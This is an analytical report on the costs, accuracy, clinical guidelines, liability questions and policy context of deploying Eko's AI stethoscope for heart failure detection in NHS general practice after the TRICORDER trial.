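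Two other figures give a rough idea of the missing price. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that Medicare, the American public insurer, had provisionally set a payment of $128.90 each time a hospital outpatient department used Sensora. This is the hospital's reimbursement rather than Eko's price, and the NHS would be very unlikely to pay that much for a 15-second check in general practice. The four AI products for heart scans that Rahim and colleagues assessed cost between £2.70 and £37.50 per scan, including set-up but not staff time.

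Staff time may cost more than the equipment. A GP's time costs £4.50 a minute, based on the figures in Rahim and colleagues. Training about ten clinicians in a practice for an hour each would take £2,700 of staff time if they were all GPs, or about £620 if they were all nurses. If the app added two minutes to a GP's examination, that would cost another £9. Both durations are guesses, because the trial's public accounts don't give the length of the training session or the extra time per examination.

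### What false alarms cost

Following up positive results adds a cost that depends on which patients GPs examine. If they examine 1,000 people and 100 have a low ejection fraction, software with the advertised sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 80% would correctly flag 91 of the 100 and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. The positive predictive value, or share of positive results that are correct, would be 34%, close to the one in three that Digital Health reported for the trial.

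If only 5% have the disease, the software finds half as many cases but gives slightly more false alarms. The table shows both examples and repeats them using the 2021 study's accuracy for a single chest recording, which is closer to what GPs did in the trial. The costs assume that every flagged patient has an echocardiogram at £64.50. That price comes from Stotles' *Awarded contract*, which records a company being paid £77,400 for 1,200 scans between June 2026 and September 2027.

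| Per 1,000 people examined | 10% have it, advertised accuracy | 5% have it, advertised accuracy | 10% have it, single recording | 5% have it, single recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 91 | 46 | 85 | 42 |
| Missed | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 190 | 275 | 290 |
| Positive predictive value | 34% | 19% | 24% | 13% |
| Cost of scans | £17,500 | £15,200 | £23,200 | £21,400 |
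| Cost of scans per case found | £192 | £334 | £273 | £505 |

Examining a lower-risk group therefore costs much more per case found, even though the total bill for scans is slightly lower. The examinations alone, at £9 each, cost £99 per case found in the first column and £198 in the second, because a smaller share of them find a case.

These totals leave out cardiology appointments and NT-proBNP blood tests. An appointment for every flagged patient would add £164 per patient, more than the scan costs. A GP should order the NT-proBNP test first, because a low result would spare many patients both the scan and the appointment. Rahim and colleagues' table of key costs doesn't include a price for the test. Each £10 of its price would add about £30 per case found at 10% prevalence and £52 at 5%, assuming the advertised accuracy.

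The additional cost would be smaller if GPs used the AI stethoscope only on patients with symptoms, as the researchers recommend, because some of those patients should have a blood test or scan anyway. Few people without symptoms would otherwise have either test, so almost all of their follow-up would be extra.

London's NHS may nevertheless try screening. OneLondon (2025), the capital's health data partnership, lists TRICORDER-PLUS as a programme to detect all three conditions "before symptoms appear". The listing came seven months after the research ethics committee gave the study an unfavourable opinion. According to the study's Health Research Authority summary, screening for heart failure has been difficult partly because there are no inexpensive and specific tests. Donated stethoscopes would make the programme cheaper to start, but the test would still not be very specific, with a positive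 predictive value of 13% to 19%. Even a prevalence of 5% may be optimistic for people without symptoms, since only about 2% of adults have heart failure of any type and many of them already know it.

### The queue for echocardiograms

Extra funding alone may not be enough to provide the scans. Using a model, Rahim and colleagues estimate that only 26% of patients with suspected heart failure are diagnosed within the six-week target, and that this falls to 10% if only a fifth of patients go to a one-stop diagnostic clinic. These estimates are rough because waits vary widely between areas, but they suggest that many areas could not handle a large increase in referrals.

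According to the same report, a scan takes about 45 minutes of a cardiac physiologist's time. Scanning the 180 people with false alarms in the first example would take 135 hours, more than three and a half working weeks. About 12,600 people a year would need follow-up if all 350 or so practices in north-west London examined as many patients as the average trial practice (133 a year) and the software flagged them at the same rate. That is more than ten times the number of scans in the £77,400 contract.

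Not all of these scans would be additional. Clinicians in EAGLE found more cases without ordering significantly more scans, and NHS GPs might do the same if they trusted a negative result enough to skip the scan. But the stethoscope is designed to detect only one type of heart failure, so a GP could not safely skip a scan based on a negative result alone. GPs would also order scans for patients it flags for valve disease.

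An ICB could instead spend the money on shortening the queue. EchoConfidence, one of the products that Rahim and colleagues assessed, costs about £4.26 per scan and speeds up the measurements and the report. In their model, it raised the share of patients meeting the six-week target from 26% to 40% and slightly reduced costs. They call the evidence very limited, and the gain would disappear if specialists had no free appointments. Still, faster scans help patients whom GPs already suspect of having heart failure, while a stethoscope that flags more people could make those patients wait longer.

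### How many diagnoses would have to move

The device pays for itself if one diagnosis moves from hospital to the community for every £2,485 spent. The table shows the estimated first-year outlay for a practice with the trial's average of ten users and 133 examinations. It uses the previous example's more favourable assumptions, that 10% of patients have the disease and that the device is as accurate as advertised.

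| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stethoscopes | Four Eko DUOs | £1,000 |
| Software | Ten Eko+ memberships, as a stand-in for the unknown price | £1,200 |
| Training | One hour each for ten GPs | £2,700 |
| Appointment time | Two extra minutes per examination | £1,200 |
| Scans | One for each of 36 flagged patients | £2,300 |
| Total | | £8,400 |

Moving one diagnosis would cover the cost of the stethoscopes and memberships alone. With staff time and scans included, breaking even would take 3.4 moved diagnoses, or one for every 39 examinations. In later years, without new equipment or training, it would take about 1.9 diagnoses.

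Neither target is easy for one practice to reach. Medcalf reports 1,342 new cases across 96 practices, or about 14 per practice. Between six and ten of those would normally be diagnosed in hospital, depending on whether the 44% or the 68% figure is right. The practice would therefore have to move between a third and just over half of these out of hospital in the first year. That looks hard, because in Bachtiger and colleagues' records only about one in five of the patients diagnosed in hospital had breathlessness, swollen ankles or fatigue in their GP notes beforehand. Some of the others must have had symptoms that nobody coded, but a GP who uses the device only on people with symptoms would never examine many of the rest.

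The break-even point also depends on the unknown prices. If the low ejection fraction software cost £37.50 per use, like the most expensive scan product, the bill for 133 uses would be about £5,000 instead of £1,200, and the practice would have to move about five diagnoses in the first year to break even, instead of 3.4. Adding a cardiology appointment for all 36 flagged patients would raise the original figure from 3.4 to 5.8. If the true saving per diagnosis is £1,560, the bottom of the implied confidence interval, the original figure rises to 5.4 even with costs unchanged.

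Savings from detecting atrial fibrillation and valve disease could reduce the £2,485 figure. Diagnosing atrial fibrillation earlier can prevent a stroke, and the figure does not include that benefit. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues call the economic case for finding these conditions in the community "compelling", but they give no estimate of the savings, and the trial did not find significantly more of either condition across the practices.

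Even if enough diagnoses moved from hospital to the community, a practice that bought its own stethoscopes would not get its money back. The saving is in hospital care, while patients diagnosed in the community cost £749 more in primary care, so the practice would also take on more work. An integrated care board would be better placed because it pays for hospital care as well, but it would save cash only if fewer admissions reduced its payments to hospitals. If other patients filled the beds, the benefit would be shorter waits for them.

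## Clinical guidelines: who should be examined and what should follow a positive result

The cost of using AI stethoscopes depends heavily on which patients GPs examine and what they do after a positive result. Health service leaders in north-west London and North Wales agreed a guideline on both points for the TRICORDER trial. Kelshiker and colleagues included it in the supplement to their protocol and call it the first regional NHS guideline for an AI tool in primary care.

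### The trial's guideline

The guideline is a flow chart with two starting points. In one, the GP already suspects heart failure. In the other, the GP has little or no suspicion of it and is listening to the patient's heart as part of a routine examination. The NT-proBNP levels are in nanograms per litre.

| GP's view beforehand | AI result | What the GP should do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects heart failure | Low ejection fraction | Order an NT-proBNP test. If above 400, refer urgently to a specialist and start treatment |
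| Suspects heart failure | Normal | Order an NT-proBNP test. Below 400, consider another diagnosis; from 400 to 2,000, refer routinely; above 2,000, refer urgently |
| Little or no suspicion | Low ejection fraction | Order an NT-proBNP test and wait for the result. If above 400, refer urgently and start treatment; if below, continue usual care |
| Little or no suspicion | Normal | Continue usual care |

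When a GP already suspects heart failure, the patient gets a blood test whatever the AI result, so a positive result changes only what happens after the test. For example, a patient with an NT-proBNP level of 1,000 could normally wait up to six weeks for a specialist, but with a positive AI result, the guideline is for the GP to refer the patient urgently and start treatment. When the GP does not suspect heart failure, a positive result leads to a blood test that the patient would not otherwise have had. If GPs followed the guideline, most of the extra diagnoses would therefore have to come from patients they did not suspect.

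Starting treatment before a heart scan is the boldest part of the guideline. A second chart gives low starting doses for bisoprolol (which slows the heart), ramipril (which lowers blood pressure) and an SGLT2 inhibitor (a type of drug first used for diabetes). The GP chooses one or two of them according to the patient's kidney function, heart rate and blood pressure, then checks kidney function again within four weeks. The chart does not cover some patients, such as those whose systolic blood pressure is between 110 and 120, so the GP would have to use their own judgement or ask a specialist.

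Long waits for echocardiograms are the best argument for starting early. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted echocardiography analysis and reporting* (2026) reports that 156,059 people in England were waiting for one in June 2025. A clinical expert told NICE's committee that about a quarter of people with suspected heart failure have still not had their scan by the time of their specialist appointment.

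Patients who start treatment before a scan may take drugs for a condition they do not have. About two-thirds of the AI's heart failure warnings in the trial were wrong, and a raised NT-proBNP level does not show which type of heart failure a patient has. Patients who test positive on both should be more likely to have a low ejection fraction, because the blood test would rule out some false positives. But the public accounts of the trial do not report how many of these patients had a low ejection fraction, or how many started treatment before a scan.

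The version of the guideline submitted with the protocol covers only heart failure. GPs who got a positive result for atrial fibrillation or valve disease would have had to rely on their usual practice, which is fairly simple for atrial fibrillation. NICE recommends checking the pulse and recording a 12-lead ECG in patients with symptoms such as palpitations, breathlessness or fainting, according to *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (2025). A 12-lead ECG would also be a sensible check on the stethoscope's single-lead trace. For valve disease, the next test is an echocardiogram, but the guideline gives no advice on whether to order one when the software detects a murmur that the GP cannot hear.

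It is also unclear how closely GPs followed the guideline. Kelshiker and colleagues warned in the protocol that variable adherence might limit the device's effect. They planned to compare adherence with the trial's main results, but do not appear to have published that comparison.

### Patients with symptoms and people without them

Examining a breathless patient to find the cause is diagnosis. Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, which leads to more false alarms and extra tests for each case found.

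In Madrid, the researchers advised using the AI stethoscope only for diagnosis, "not for routine checks in healthy people", in the words of a British Heart Foundation press release that Fox News quotes. Digital Health reported the same advice when the Lancet paper came out.

This is stricter than the trial's guideline, which let GPs use the AI on anyone whose heart they were listening to anyway. It also seems to exclude many of the patients in whom the AI could lead to extra diagnoses, because GPs already order blood tests for people they suspect of having heart failure.

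However, a GP may not suspect heart failure in a patient who has symptoms of it. The GP may put a smoker's breathlessness down to lung disease, or swollen ankles down to a blood pressure tablet. Lawson and colleagues found that about half of the patients with warning signs had no test, scan or referral on record in the six months before their diagnosis. The AI stethoscope could help many of these patients without any screening. A new guideline should therefore list the symptoms that call for an AI examination, rather than ask whether the GP suspects heart failure, because the device is mainly meant to raise that suspicion.

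Another option is to examine people at higher risk, as Dannii Dougherty suggests in Hinze's article. If that includes people with diabetes or high blood pressure who feel well, it is still screening, but of a narrower group. There is some randomised evidence for this kind of use. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues describe a trial in Nigeria in which an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of pregnancy-related cardiomyopathy, a weakness of the heart muscle, compared with routine obstetric care. The software was also very accurate in that trial. However, pregnant women in Nigeria are so different from older patients in British general practice that the result justifies running a similar trial in Britain but not starting to screen.

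### The national position on screening for atrial fibrillation

The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) advises the government and the NHS on screening. It does not recommend a national programme for atrial fibrillation, a position it last reviewed in August 2019. UK NSC's *Adult screening programme* gives three reasons:

- There are different types of atrial fibrillation, and they may not all carry the same risk of stroke.
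- Nobody knows how well treatment works in people found through screening.
- It is not clear that screening is better than the current approach to finding and managing the condition.

Treatment is the most important of these for the AI stethoscope. Anticoagulants (drugs that make blood less likely to clot) reduce strokes related to atrial fibrillation by two-thirds, according to *Screening for atrial fibrillation*, but also increase the risk of bleeding. That trade-off may be worse for someone who feels well and whose irregular rhythm comes and goes.

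The committee plans to review the evidence again after SAFER, a randomised trial testing whether screening with single-lead ECGs prevents strokes. SAFER has finished recruiting and screening patients, and follow-up should end in 2027. Its result will be relevant to the AI stethoscope, which also records a single-lead ECG, though SAFER screened people intermittently, whereas a GP would usually make one 15-second recording. Until then, using the device to check all older patients for atrial fibrillation under a local guideline would be the kind of screening that the committee does not recommend nationally.

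### NICE has yet to assess the device

NICE does not appear to have assessed any AI stethoscope or added one to its heart failure guideline. When it described the usual route to diagnosis in May 2026, it did not mention AI stethoscopes. GPs who buy one therefore have no national advice on what to do with its results.

Two kinds of NICE guidance could fill the gap. A clinical guideline covers care for a whole condition, while HealthTech guidance covers whether the NHS should fund particular products for a particular use. NICE draws this distinction in its replies to critics in *Draft Guidance Collated Comments*. HealthTech guidance would be the natural place to start, because the researchers designed TRICORDER with the funding decision in mind.

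NICE's May guidance is a good indication of how it might approach that decision, because it also concerns AI for diagnosing heart failure. It covers four products that measure and report on heart scans: EchoConfidence, EchoGo Heart Failure, Ligence Heart and Us2.ai. (Us2.ai's maker, EKO Pte Ltd, is not the stethoscope company Eko Health.) Under the guidance, "more research is needed" on all four "before they can be funded by the NHS". Until then, hospitals should pay for them only with company, research or non-core NHS money.

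NICE considered 19 studies, and its committee thought the software's diagnostic performance was generally good. In a British community clinic, EchoConfidence analysed the measurements from a scan in 3.2 seconds, while two human readers each took more than nine minutes. In the economic model, it saved about £3 per patient.

But the committee wanted evidence that faster analysis would lead to more appointments and shorter waits, and there was none. Clinicians might even lose time by checking the software's work. Most of the studies were retrospective, many were from outside the UK, and some left out complex cases or poor-quality images. The committee listed gaps in the evidence on:

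- the time that the whole procedure takes
- the time to diagnosis and treatment, and patients' quality of life
- accuracy in groups that resemble the UK population
- ease of use, and whether staff trust the results enough not to repeat the work
- wrong diagnoses and software failures
- the later costs of treatment, and the quality of life of treated and untreated patients

The decision also affects the idea of buying EchoConfidence, rather than AI stethoscopes, to shorten the queue for scans. An integrated care board that follows NICE could still try this, but not with its core budget.

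### How TRICORDER would measure up

The AI stethoscope has better evidence than the scan software on several of these points, but much of it is unfavourable.

| What NICE wants to know | AI for heart scans | AI stethoscope |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work in the NHS? | Two UK studies, neither of them showing the effect on NHS hospital waits | A randomised trial in 205 UK practices |
| Do patients benefit? | No evidence of shorter waits | No increase in heart failure diagnoses and no shift away from hospital diagnosis |
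| How accurate is it in everyday use? | Generally good in studies, uncertain in routine care | About one in three heart failure warnings correct |
| Will staff use it? | More research needed | 70% of practices stopped or used it infrequently |
| Is it worth the money? | Possibly, for two of the products | No published cost results from the trial |

The Pumping Marvellous Foundation, a heart failure charity that helped to design TRICORDER, strongly objected to NICE's draft. It argued that nobody disputed the scan software's clinical value, and that NICE should help the NHS collect any missing data. It also complained of a double standard, pointing out that a study of Us2.ai had included 867 patients in Glasgow, whereas NICE had approved the heart failure drug sacubitril valsartan based on a trial with only 242 UK patients.

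NICE replied that the Glasgow study had not measured procedure times or tested the scan software as an addition to standard care. The number of British patients therefore did not matter, because the study had not measured the time savings that were supposed to justify the software's cost. The benefit expected from the AI stethoscope is earlier diagnosis, which TRICORDER measured directly and did not find.

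If NICE assessed the device now, it would probably, at best, issue another call for more research. Its early-use guidance is for products that could meet an unmet need but require more evidence for routine use (NICE, 2026). The AI stethoscope arguably fits that description, because a version linked to patient records and used only on people with symptoms might do better. But NICE would also have to consider a large trial in which supplying the device made no measurable difference, which is harder to dismiss than a lack of evidence.

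NICE does sometimes recommend AI for heart disease. In December 2026 it backed CaRi-Heart, which analyses CT scans of the heart's arteries. The British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026) describes the tool as predicting the risk of a heart attack up to ten years ahead.

The claim that CaRi-Heart can predict heart attacks is different from the one TRICORDER tested, and it needs different evidence. Researchers can check a prediction without changing how doctors work, by following people who have had the scan and recording who has a heart attack, although the prediction is useful only if it leads to better treatment. The software also uses a scan that the patient is already having, so no one has to remember an extra examination in a ten-minute appointment, which is the step at which the AI stethoscope most clearly failed. CaRi-Heart's approval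 is therefore weak support for recommending a device that depends on GPs choosing to use it.

### When the device and the doctor disagree

If the AI indicates a low ejection fraction in someone the GP thinks is well, the trial's guideline bases the next step on an NT-proBNP test. Patients with a result below 400 return to usual care. This seems sensible given how often the AI is wrong, and it costs far less than scanning everyone the device flags.

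The reverse case, in which a GP suspects heart failure in a breathless patient but the AI result is normal, is more dangerous. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite a negative predictive value of 98% for an AI stethoscope in 2,960 American adults, meaning that 98% of the people it cleared had an ejection fraction above 40%. Most people in such a group would have had one above 40% anyway, so the figure is less reassuring than it sounds.

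The software would miss nearly half of all heart failure cases, counting every type, even at its 2021 accuracy. The trial's guideline protects those patients by requiring the blood test whenever the GP suspects heart failure, whatever the AI result. Any later guideline should keep that rule.

The rule helps less when the GP is undecided. A GP with a slight suspicion could see a normal result, decide that the suspicion was "low" after all, and skip the blood test. Listing the symptoms that require a test would make this less likely, because the software's result does not change whether a patient has swollen ankles.

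The flow chart also gives no next step for a patient whose GP suspects heart failure and whose AI result is positive, but whose NT-proBNP level is below 400. Some people with heart failure have levels below NICE's threshold, so a GP might reasonably order a scan or ask a cardiologist for advice.

### Who is responsible for harm

A GP using the device needs to know who would be held responsible if a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary drug harmed a patient. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked whether existing rules dealt adequately with harm from AI in NHS clinical decisions. The government answered on 17 June that clinicians remain responsible for decisions about patient care and must use their professional judgement when working with AI (Department of Health and Social Care, *NHS*, 2026).

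But the answer said that an incident would probably involve several parties, and that clinicians would share responsibility with the others according to the circumstances. Clinical negligence law, professional standards and product liability rules would still apply. The Department of Health and Social Care called these a strong basis, but accepted that AI raises new questions about how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, software licensors and users. It had asked NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, to examine how the current rules apply and make them clearer.

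After a positive result from the AI stethoscope, a GP might follow the trial's guideline and start a patient on ramipril before a scan, and the drug might damage the patient's kidneys. If the scan then showed a normal heart, the patient might blame the GP who prescribed the drug, the company whose software gave the false alarm, or the health service leaders who approved the guideline. The ministerial answer does not settle how a court would divide the blame.

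A guideline gives the GP some protection because it shows what the local health service considered reasonable, but the GP still needs to use judgement. NICE states that its own guidance "does not override the individual responsibility of healthcare professionals" to make the right decision for each patient. Kelshiker and colleagues take the same view of the trial's guideline, and add that acting on a result requires the patient's informed consent.

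The low ejection fraction result is the hardest for GPs to judge, because they cannot check it by looking at the trace. If a GP ignores a warning and the patient is later admitted with heart failure, the record of that warning could look bad, whereas a GP who never switched the AI on would have no such record. Some GPs may therefore see the device as a legal risk, and others may order a blood test after every warning to protect themselves. A clear rule that GPs can stop investigating after a normal NT-proBNP result in a patient without symptoms would help with both problems.

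## July to December 2026: England's cardiovascular plan and where deployment stands

The government published its cardiovascular disease framework on 7 July 2026. Neither the framework nor its technical annex mentions AI stethoscopes or TRICORDER. Ten weeks earlier, Baroness Merron had listed digital stethoscope recordings among the AI tools the government was supporting.

Timing does not explain the omission, because the Lancet paper came out about halfway through officials' consultation with doctors, charities and companies, which ran from September 2025 to April 2026. The British Heart Foundation, which had supported the trial, sat on the expert group that helped shape the plan, so at least some of the people involved probably knew the result.

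### The goal and the 12 priorities

The main goal of the Department of Health and Social Care's *Cardiovascular disease (CVD) modern service framework (MSF)* (2026) is to cut premature deaths (those before the age of 75) from heart disease and stroke in England by 25% within ten years. There are about 33,000 such deaths a year. The target is based on the age-adjusted rate, which would have to fall from about 66 deaths per 100,000 people in 2024 to about 49 in 2034.

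For the next three years, the NHS and local councils are supposed to concentrate on 12 priorities. The table gives one measure for each.

| Priority | Measure | Starting point | Three-year aim | Ten-year aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | Adults who smoke | 10.4% | Sustained fall | Sustained fall, eventually to almost zero |
| Finding people with risk factors | Eligible people aged 40–74 who have an NHS Health Check each year | 9% | 11% | 15% |
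| SGLT2 inhibitors | Patients with heart failure, kidney disease or type 2 diabetes who take them | About 24% | 68% | 80% |
| High blood pressure | Patients treated to target | 71% | 75% | 85% |
| Cholesterol in people at risk | Patients on cholesterol-lowering drugs | 57% | 72% | 80% |
| Diabetes checks | Patients who get eight annual checks | 56% | 65% | 75% |
| Care of existing heart and circulatory disease | Patients with cholesterol at target | 47% | 69% | 80% |
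| Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction | Patients on all four recommended types of drug | 25% | 55% | 75% |
| Stroke care | Patients who reach a stroke unit within four hours | 48% | 75% | 85% |
| Bleeding in the brain | Patients treated within an hour of arrival | 34% | 50% | 75% |
| Major heart attacks | Patients whose artery is reopened within 150 minutes of the call for help | 59% | 73% | 89% |
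| Rehabilitation | Eligible patients who start it | 45% | 55% | 70% |

Meeting all these targets would still not achieve the goal. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Technical annex* (2026) estimates that England needs about 9,000 fewer premature deaths in 2034 than it would have at current death rates. The figure is 7,400 if death rates among people in their early seventies keep falling. Delivering the priorities in full would prevent 3,850 to 4,900 deaths, roughly half of what is needed. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as healthier food, cleaner air or new treatments.

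To choose the priorities, officials modelled how many deaths before age 75 each of 19 candidates could prevent. Experts ranked a long list of proposals, and a committee also considered practical questions such as whether the NHS had the staff to expand each one. The annex does not list the unsuccessful candidates, so it is unclear whether anyone proposed AI stethoscopes. They would have done badly in the modelling, because estimating deaths prevented requires knowing how many extra patients the device gets diagnosed, and TRICORDER's best estimate was zero.

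### Finding heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease

Two of the 12 priorities cover heart failure, but both are about treating people already diagnosed. One is for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, the type the AI stethoscope is meant to detect. It aims to have 55% of patients whose GP record shows this type taking all four recommended types of drug within three years.

This target gives practices little reason to look for new cases. Suppose a practice has 40 recorded patients and 22 of them (55%) take all four types of drug. If its GPs find four more patients who have yet to start treatment, the figure drops to 50%. The practice would appear to be doing worse until the new patients were taking all four.

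Heart failure teams also have a lot of other work to do to meet the target. Of the 920,000 people in England with a diagnosis, Fuat estimated that 63% have the reduced type, while the Department of Health and Social Care gives about 45%, citing a national audit. On those figures, raising the share of these patients on all four types of drug from 25% to 55% would mean getting another 124,000 to 174,000 people onto all four. The number in the official measure will be smaller, because GPs often do not record which type a patient has.

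The lower share would also mean the AI stethoscope misses more heart failure. If only 45% of patients have the type it can detect, it would catch about 38% of all cases, even at its 2021 sensitivity for a single chest recording.

Earlier diagnosis of heart failure appears in a second list of 13 "wider actions", which the government expects the NHS to keep delivering but has not set targets for. It left these actions out of the priorities either because performance was already high or because they would prevent fewer premature deaths within ten years. The second reason must apply to heart failure diagnosis, because performance there is clearly not high. According to the annex, many people are breathless for a long time before diagnosis, and a significant proportion are diagnosed during an emergency admission.

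The government's remedy is the national breathlessness pathway, a standard way of assessing people with long-term breathlessness that includes blood tests and referral for a heart scan. Because the pathway starts with breathlessness, the GP does not need to suspect heart failure first. The AI stethoscope is meant to prompt the same blood test, so the more consistently GPs test breathless patients, the fewer missed cases there are for the device to find.

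Screening could reach people who have not gone to a GP with symptoms, but the NHS Health Check does not include an NT-proBNP test. The government wants to try new ways of finding cases and has commissioned a review of what the check should cover. Even if the NHS added the test, the check would miss many people who develop heart failure after 74, the upper age limit.

Atrial fibrillation gets slightly more attention, as one of the risk factors the NHS is supposed to look for under the second priority. However, success is measured by attendance at Health Checks rather than new diagnoses, so the government has not set a target for finding atrial fibrillation. This is consistent with the UK National Screening Committee's decision not to recommend a screening programme. About nine in ten people with diagnosed atrial fibrillation and a high risk of stroke already take anticoagulants, so there is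 limited room for improvement in that group.

The framework's action on valve disease is to improve access to aortic valve procedures, which helps only people who have already been diagnosed. The annex calls faster diagnosis "critical" and cites an estimate that 59.3% of people with severe aortic stenosis will die within five years without proactive management, but the framework has no action on listening for murmurs in GP surgeries or pharmacies.

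The target probably explains much of this. It covers only deaths before 75, and heart failure and valve disease mostly affect older people.

### What the plan includes on AI

Over the next decade, the Department of Health and Social Care expects an AI health coach to advise millions of people, wearable devices to track their risk, and software to search health data for those who need help. A fictional example of how this might work in 2036 does not include any kind of stethoscope. In it, an AI tool identifies a patient called Abdul as high-risk from his records, he checks his blood pressure with his phone, and a clinician reviews his test results remotely.

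The plan's AI tools for heart failure work on scans. One predicts heart failure from heart CT scans up to five years before it develops. Another identifies a reduced ejection fraction from echocardiograms. NICE had asked for more research on that kind of software two months earlier. Neither tool would help a GP decide whether to refer a breathless patient, because the patient would already need to have had a scan.

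The government expects these changes only if there is enough evidence, money and agreement. It also separates technologies the NHS can spread now from those that need more development or robust evidence "before rollout is considered". TRICORDER's result would put the AI stethoscope in the second group.

Excluding the device from the 12 priorities was therefore reasonable. It is harder to see why the discussion of AI leaves out TRICORDER. A paragraph on what went wrong would have helped any ICB considering the device or another AI tool that depends on busy GPs remembering to use it.

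Some of the trial's lessons appear in the framework, but without any mention of the trial. The two doctors who led work on the framework, Jessica Randall-Carrick and Sir Andrew Goddard, write that they heard repeatedly that new technology does not meet the needs of patients or staff. According to a later passage, "all the technology in the world will not improve patient care" unless trained staff use it as part of their work.

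Randall-Carrick and Goddard also argue that the NHS relies on slow specialist tests for heart failure when it needs something simpler that non-specialist staff can use near patients' homes. Eko Health could fairly say this describes its AI stethoscope, but it also describes an NT-proBNP test, especially if a nurse could get the result from a portable device during the appointment. The government wants more evidence on this kind of portable testing.

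They also urge ICBs to "avoid duplicating 'pilots'". An ICB would be duplicating a pilot if it handed out AI stethoscopes with one training session and no link to patient records. Nobody has tested such a link with this device, so a randomised comparison of practices with and without one would not repeat earlier work.

### What ICBs must do, and with what money

The government holds ICBs and local councils accountable for results in their areas. Under the framework, each ICB should:

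- name a clinical lead for heart, kidney and metabolic disease
- write the priorities into its contracts with providers
- monitor GP practices and other services, and help the weakest to improve
- narrow the gap between the best and worst performers.

An ICB that is behind on the 12 priorities will have to produce a three-year improvement plan. If it keeps falling short, it can expect closer supervision. The government may also judge that an ICB has failed to deliver if it doesn't narrow the gap, even if the area's average improves.

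ICBs do not have to buy any particular device. They can pay for AI stethoscopes, but these would do little to improve the figures on which the government will judge them. A board under pressure to improve blood pressure control would have good reason to fund that first.

The plan also provides no new money for local services. The annex refers to "the absence of additional funding", and the government wants ICBs to deliver the priorities with existing resources. At the earlier estimate of £8,400 per practice for the first year, supplying 100 practices with AI stethoscopes would mean diverting about £840,000 from other uses. The framework includes up to £50 million for a research consortium on inequalities in heart disease, run with the British Heart Foundation. The consortium's aims include better detection, so researchers could conceivably use some of the money to study the device.

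The government plans new payment arrangements that link savings from fewer emergency admissions to investment in community services. If AI stethoscopes save hospitals money, some of it could eventually return to the practices that paid for them.

The details depend on a delivery plan that officials promised for the autumn but do not appear to have published by early December. On 2 October the Department of Health and Social Care corrected one estimate about cholesterol treatment in the annex and published an *Equality impact assessment* (2026).

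### How heart organisations responded

In the British Heart Foundation's *Government publishes new plan to save thousands of lives*, Bryan Williams, the charity's chief scientific and medical officer, welcomed the plan's emphasis on prevention. In August, Tarmahomed and Stapleton wrote in the charity's *What England's cardiovascular disease 'framework' could mean for you* that success should mean earlier diagnosis, but that questions remained about funding, staffing and how the government would report progress. They gave blood pressure and cholesterol checks as examples of finding problems earlier. Neither response mentions AI stethoscopes, although the charity had praised the device a year earlier.

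The British Cardiovascular Society's *BCS comments on the Government's CVD MSF* was more critical. The society, which represents heart specialists, supports earlier detection but warns that moving work into the community will not be enough. Its president, André Ng, called for sustained investment in diagnostics, imaging and the staff who carry out heart tests. AI stethoscopes also depend on this capacity, because every patient they correctly flag for heart failure still needs a scan.

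Ng also wanted more emphasis on atrial fibrillation, including systematic case-finding and digital technologies. This was the closest either organisation came to supporting something like the AI stethoscope. Atrial fibrillation is also the condition for which a benefit in TRICORDER is most plausible. But Ng did not name any device, and a simple handheld ECG recorder would fit the description just as well.

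### What happened to the extension

In 2025, the researchers planned to extend the AI stethoscope to more practices in Wales, south London and Sussex. The strongest public evidence of any expansion there is still Eko Health's January 2026 press release, which referred to "expanded use" in all three areas. We found no board paper, contract or local notice confirming it in any of them.

England's CVD framework does not apply in Wales, so the decision belongs to the Welsh health service. Health Technology Wales, the national body that assesses medical devices and other non-drug technologies, does not appear to have published an assessment of any AI stethoscope. Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board, which took part in the trial, does not appear to have announced whether it will keep using the device. If the extension was meant for North Wales, it might be difficult to evaluate, because the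 researchers could get only area-wide totals from there during the trial.

**South London.** The only further clue is OneLondon's listing of TRICORDER-PLUS, and that does not show that any south London practice has received stethoscopes.

**Sussex.** Nothing was found beyond the repeated one-line mentions of the county.

It is unclear what happened to the stethoscopes in trial practices that stopped using them, or whether anyone still pays for the software in practices that kept using them, now that the funded project has ended. The Eko DUO has a two-year warranty in British shops. If the trial's devices had the same terms, their cover would have run out between late 2025 and the middle of 2026, and a practice whose stethoscope breaks now may have to buy a replacement itself.

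The extension could have gone ahead despite the lack of records. A hundred stethoscopes would cost about £25,000 before VAT, which may be too small a purchase to appear in public contract notices. Imperial had also planned to donate devices for TRICORDER-PLUS, and a donation might not need a contract. A few dozen practices could therefore be using AI stethoscopes without any public sign of it, though a large programme paid for by an ICB would be much harder to miss.

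A bigger concern is that nobody appears to have published any results from these areas, not even a count of recordings. The government's planned atlas of promising NHS work on heart disease would be an obvious place to report them.

### The AI tools that the NHS did choose

In 2026, NHS England selected other AI tools for national rollout, including triage in the NHS App and software that takes notes during consultations. The case for them is largely that they save staff time, which is also one of the main benefits the Department of Health and Social Care expects from AI in heart care. A GP can tell within a few days whether note-taking software is reducing paperwork. The AI stethoscope adds a task to the appointment, and its benefits are rarely as easy to see.

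The AI stethoscope also needs different evidence from note-taking software, because it has to change what happens to patients to be worth buying. Note-taking software can be worth buying without leading to more diagnoses, as long as it is accurate and saves doctors more time than they spend checking it. However, saving time does not guarantee that doctors will keep using the software, as the GPs who gave it up show.

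The framework also promotes a non-AI digital service for heart failure. At Barts Health, a group of London hospitals, patients send in daily blood pressure and heart rate readings and symptom reports from home, and specialist pharmacists use them to adjust the drugs. In its first 18 months the service treated 329 patients. Getting their treatment right took 8.6 weeks, compared with a typical 9 to 15 months, and none had an unplanned admission for heart failure.

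Those figures do not come from a randomised comparison, so they are weaker evidence than a trial like TRICORDER could provide, and the service's patients may have been healthier or more motivated than most. But a separate randomised trial had already shown that increasing the drugs quickly reduces deaths, so Barts had to find a practical way to deliver a treatment known to work. For the AI stethoscope, it is still uncertain whether more consistent use would lead to more diagnoses.

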